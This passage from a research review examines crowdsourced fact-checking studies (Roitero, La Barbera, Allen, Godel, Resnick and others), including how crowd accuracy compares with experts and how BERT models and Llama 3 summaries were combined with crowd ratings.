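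News coverage related to some claims had also changed. Early in the pandemic, fast-food restaurants were turning truck drivers away, as one mostly true statement claimed. Once that problem ended, journalists wrote about a shortage of drivers instead, and workers had trouble finding the original story. So a claim can become harder to check over time, even though elapsed time did not explain the overall decline.

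In other cases, workers found evidence for only part of a claim. Michael Bloomberg said that Donald Trump had fired the government's pandemic team and had been cutting funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PolitiFact rated this half true. Workers who relied on general websites could confirm one part without checking the other.

The crowd rated four "pants on fire" statements "true", probably because workers were judging whether the person had really said them. In one, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he did not think that anyone under 25 had died in the pandemic nationwide. Workers linked to fact-checking pages about such statements, and some even wrote that the claim was false, but they still chose "true". This suggests that some of the crowd's errors came from the task rather than from poor judgment, and a clearer question might prevent them.

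On the 13 statements in the largest group, workers had mostly overridden a verdict they had found, so clearer wording would not help. Some workers excused the false claim that Bill Gates had said church services could not resume until everyone was vaccinated, calling it an exaggeration that conveyed how serious the situation was. Workers also doubted true claims, such as a governor's statement that nobody had suggested cancelling Mardi Gras.

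Fear of the virus helps to explain the five statements that workers rated in the middle of the scale despite finding a verdict. Bloggers had claimed that hair weaves made in China might carry the coronavirus, and PolitiFact rated the claim "pants on fire". Some workers reasoned that it was safer to avoid Chinese products anyway, which may be a sensible precaution but is not evidence that the claim is true.

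A worker could have a good reason to override a verdict, but the reasons Roitero and colleagues describe were mostly about how plausible a claim sounded or how dangerous it would be to ignore. Better search results would not have stopped workers from overriding verdicts for those reasons.

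## How the findings fared in later and independent work

A statement can be accurate and still mislead, for instance by leaving out half the story, and a single truthfulness score can't show this. In June 2020 the group therefore had 200 new workers on Mechanical Turk judge its 180 political statements on several dimensions (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*). Workers rated each statement's overall truthfulness and supplied a link. They then said how far they agreed that the statement was correct, neutral, comprehensible, precise, complete and informative, and that its speaker was trustworthy.

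The researchers concluded that each of the seven scores measures something the others don't. On the American statements, overall truthfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with average correctness but only 0.42 with comprehensibility. But none of the combinations of scores they tried agreed with the experts more closely than the overall score alone.

The workers may not have given the extra questions much thought. They spent an average of 85 seconds on the overall verdict. The times for the other scores rise by about a second each, in the order the article lists them, from 3 seconds for correctness to 9.4 for informativeness. These times look like running totals, which would mean workers spent roughly one second on each score.

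Soprano and colleagues seemed to have more success when they trained a machine-learning classifier on the ratings and the text of the workers' searches and chosen links. It picked the right PolitiFact label 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. However, ten workers had searched for each statement, and the researchers don't mention keeping all ten ratings together when they split the data for training and testing. The classifier relied mostly on the search text, so it may have recognised statements it had already seen. Its score hardly changed when the researchers left out the seven extra ratings.

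The extra scores could still help explain a verdict, for example by showing that workers found a claim correct but incomplete. Checking such explanations would require experts' scores on the same seven questions, which the researchers did not have.

### A new platform and a simpler task

In a 2024 follow-up, La Barbera and colleagues tried to make this design work. They attributed its weak results to a long and cluttered task, old statements and possibly a low-quality crowd. They also compared their results with a 2022 experiment by Draws and colleagues, which had used much the same task with other statements and done no better. For the new study they recruited through Prolific, a site that other researchers had found to supply better data than Mechanical Turk.

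| | Multidimensional study (2021) | Follow-up (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| Workers | 200 | 200 |
| Statements | 180, American and Australian | 120, all from PolitiFact in 2022 |
| Statements per worker, with checks | 11 | 8 |
| Truthfulness scale | Five levels of agreement | PolitiFact's six labels |
| Layout | Everything on one screen | Five steps, with the search before the rating |
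| Pay | $2 | £3 (about $3.60) |
| Share of starters who finished | 29% | 73% |
| True-or-false accuracy | 0.571 | 0.817 |
| Alpha, crowd average and experts | 0.204 | 0.681 |
| Alpha among workers | 0.089 | 0.219 |
| Mean squared error | 2.497 | 1.484 |

The last row gives the average squared distance, in steps on the six-level scale, between the crowd's score and the expert label. Someone who put every statement in the middle of the scale would score about 2.92 on evenly spread labels, so the older crowd did only slightly better than that. The new crowd's error was about half the older crowd's. Workers still disagreed a good deal with one another, with an alpha of 0.219, but by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of ten workers' scores has a reliability of about 0.74, up from 0.49.

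La Barbera and colleagues report the older accuracy figures inconsistently. In their review of earlier work, they give 0.571 for the political-statements study, 0.580 for the multidimensional study and 0.627 for Draws and colleagues. In their results, they give 0.571 for the multidimensional study and 0.580 for Draws and colleagues. At least one set must be wrong, so the figure for the political-statements study is also uncertain. The follow-up's accuracy was still 19 percentage points above the highest of these figures.

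La Barbera and colleagues credit both the platform and the redesign. Their experiment can't separate the two, because they changed the platform, statements, scale, layout and pay at once. They acknowledge this and say their impression is that the workers mattered more, but that confirming it would require varying one feature at a time. The repeated COVID-19 rounds support that impression, since the quality of the answers fell sharply while the task stayed the same.

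In *Collecting Cost-Effective, High-Quality Truthfulness Assessments with LLM Summarized Evidence*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) reused the follow-up's dataset with new Prolific workers, dropped the seven extra questions and supplied web pages instead of asking workers to search. Among workers who read full pages, single ratings had a mean squared error of 3.06, and averages of five had 1.65. If independent errors shrink in proportion to the number of raters, averages of ten would have an error of about 1.47, almost the same as the follow-up's 1.484. So the follow-up's good result was probably not due to luck with one group of workers, and it didn't depend on the extra questions or on workers doing their own searches. The platform, the newer statements or the six-label scale could still explain it.

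In the follow-up, the researchers also changed some of their earlier advice. In 2021 they had told others not to use agreement among workers as a sign of quality. In 2024 they found that workers who agreed more with the rest of the crowd also agreed more with the experts, with a correlation of 0.785, so an employer could use agreement to find good workers without paying an expert. They also recommended keeping only some of the seven dimensions, in particular accuracy and the speaker's trustworthiness.

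The evidence on politics was less convincing. Democrats and independents reached accuracies of about 0.76 and Republicans 0.65, all below the whole crowd's 0.817, and the researchers took this as confirmation that diversity matters. But the whole crowd's score was based on ten ratings per statement and each political group's on fewer, so the whole crowd would probably have scored higher even if politics made no difference.

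### What other teams found

Three American teams ran similar experiments on news articles at about the same time. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking. They asked 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers to rate articles from the headline and opening sentence, showed some of them the publisher's name as well, and formed crowds with equal numbers from each political side. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The ratings of crowds of eight who saw the publisher's name correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and those of crowds of 12 who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. Crowds of 22 who saw the publisher's name reached 0.66.

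That comparison favours the crowd, because Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to match because it contains less noise. If the fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, the crowd's 0.66 corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker. The crowd did almost as well as a professional, which is impressive for people who had read only two sentences.

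Godel, Sanderson and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Moderating with the Mob* (2021). They had professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judge each of 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-checking site had looked at it. The team published the main figures in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021). A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Ordinary crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that combined the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

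Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) reused articles from both teams in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. They collected 54 ratings for each of 368 articles under each of three conditions, with equal numbers from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Some workers only read the article, some also had to search for evidence, and some reviewed links the searchers had found. They then calculated how many workers it took to predict one journalist's rating as well as one, two or three other journalists could.

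| Workers' task | To equal one journalist | To equal two | To equal three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.69 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read and search | 3.40 | 7.08 | 15.22 |
| Read and review others' links | 3.80 | 13.55 | More than 54 |

Searching also brought the ratings of liberals and conservatives closer together, with the correlation between their average ratings rising from 0.819 without research to 0.876 with it. This is the best support for requiring workers to find a link, as all the Spina group's main experiments did. However, Resnick and colleagues point out that the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with, because only 28% of the people assigned to the search condition passed the entry stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read.

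Looking up a false news story can also make people more likely to believe it, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. A news release on Scimex, *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, reports a 19% increase in a test with 3,006 people and recently published stories. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality pages. Resnick's workers and the Spina group's searched well after publication, when better pages had had time to appear.

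### Why the results disagree

Political imbalance does not seem to explain why the political-statements study did worse than Allen's balanced crowds. The Spina group's crowds had about twice as many Democrats as Republicans. In the search condition, Resnick and colleagues needed about two liberals to equal a journalist, but between five and six conservatives. A crowd that leans liberal should therefore match fact-checkers better than a balanced one.

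Some of the disagreement comes from how each team measured accuracy. La Barbera and colleagues list Allen's accuracy as 0.826, close to their own 0.817, but Allen's figure covers only the articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed. On the others, about half the set, it was 0.742. Resnick's team noted that with only 135 articles, Godel's accuracy figures have a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is larger than the seven-point gap between crowds of 25 (62%) and a professional (69%).

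The age of the items is a more plausible explanation. Resnick's workers rated 98 of the fringe articles that Godel's team had used, but weeks or months later, and panels of 19 or more then did better than three journalists. Because the articles were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference. But Resnick's workers also had to search, and the journalists were different people, so the comparison doesn't prove that timing mattered. Still, Godel's team was the only one of these three to test crowds on fresh news, and it got the worst result. The Spina group used only claims that fact-checkers had already judged.

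No independent team appears to have published a direct critique of the 2020 studies, and the sharpest criticism remains the group's own description of its early results as sub-optimal. Resnick and colleagues cite the group's second trial run and the multidimensional study as examples of using finer rating scales and asking workers for evidence. They add that nobody had tested whether requiring evidence helped.

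### Volunteers on social media

Twitter (now X) launched Birdwatch in 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Its users attach notes to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. Saeed, Gianluca Demartini and others (2022) compared these volunteers with professional fact-checkers. According to La Barbera and colleagues, the study found that the volunteers relied on different sources from the experts and worked efficiently at a scale the experts could not match. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would adopt a similar system as it cut back on paid fact-checking.

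The Spina group's results don't carry over easily to systems where volunteers choose what to rate. The group's workers had to rate whatever statements they received, including ones that bored them or suited their politics, whereas volunteers choose what annoys them. In a 2022 study of Birdwatch, Allen and two co-authors found that users were more likely to give bad ratings to tweets from political opponents. Resnick and colleagues also warn that letting people pick what they review invites manipulation, because an organised group can target the same post. Random assignment makes this much harder. But volunteers can go straight to claims about subjects they know well, an advantage that paid workers with three minutes per statement lack.

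### Crowds and language models

The 2025 experiment mainly tested whether software could do some of the workers' reading. Roitero and colleagues gave 100 workers full web pages and another 100 workers summaries written by Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta. Individual workers chose the exact PolitiFact label 31% of the time in both groups, but those with summaries made about 15% more judgments per hour. Roitero and colleagues put the increase at "nearly double" in their conclusion, but their timings (20.5 hours for 600 ratings with summaries, compared with 23.67 with full pages) support the lower figure.

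Workers who read summaries agreed more with one another but no more with the experts. Resnick and colleagues had found a similar pattern when workers reviewed a shared set of links. Their ratings were more consistent than those of workers who did their own searches, but large panels of them predicted journalists' judgments less well. Averaging doesn't correct for what a shared summary leaves out, because every worker misses the same information. In the 2025 experiment, average ratings were slightly less accurate with summaries (a squared error of 1.77 against 1.65), but the difference was not significant.

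Software can also judge statements itself. *Enhancing Fact-Checking* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Zeng and colleagues, three of them from Udine, combined the follow-up's crowd ratings with the output of BERT and two related language models. When statements were classed only as true or false, the models alone scored about 0.7, the crowd 0.816, and the best combination 0.875. The best combination got seven more of the 120 statements right than the crowd did, and the researchers chose it from several methods they tried. The models did better on the middle labels and the crowd on the extremes, which is a good reason to combine them.

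BERT dates from 2018 and Llama 3 from 2024. Both are far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so neither experiment shows whether a crowd would still improve the results of the best current models.

In the 2024 follow-up, Spina and his colleagues write that their aim is "not to replace experts" but to make experts' work more cost-effective. Following an earlier article by Demartini, Mizzaro and Spina, they place experts at one end of a spectrum and automatic classifiers at the other, with crowds linking the two. Spina also works with professional fact-checkers as a research collaborator of RMIT ABC Fact Check.

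Facebook tried one version of this division of labour in a project called Community Review, in which paid crowd workers picked out suspicious posts and outside fact-checkers made the final decision. Resnick and colleagues argue that a crowd in this role can be smaller and cheaper, because a professional will catch its false alarms. But a false post that the crowd misses may never reach a professional. Crowds tend to err in that direction. Of the 600 ratings that workers made from full web pages in the 2025 experiment, 237 were too generous to the statement and 176 were too harsh. A platform that used a crowd this way would have to send fact-checkers many posts that the crowd considered only slightly doubtful.
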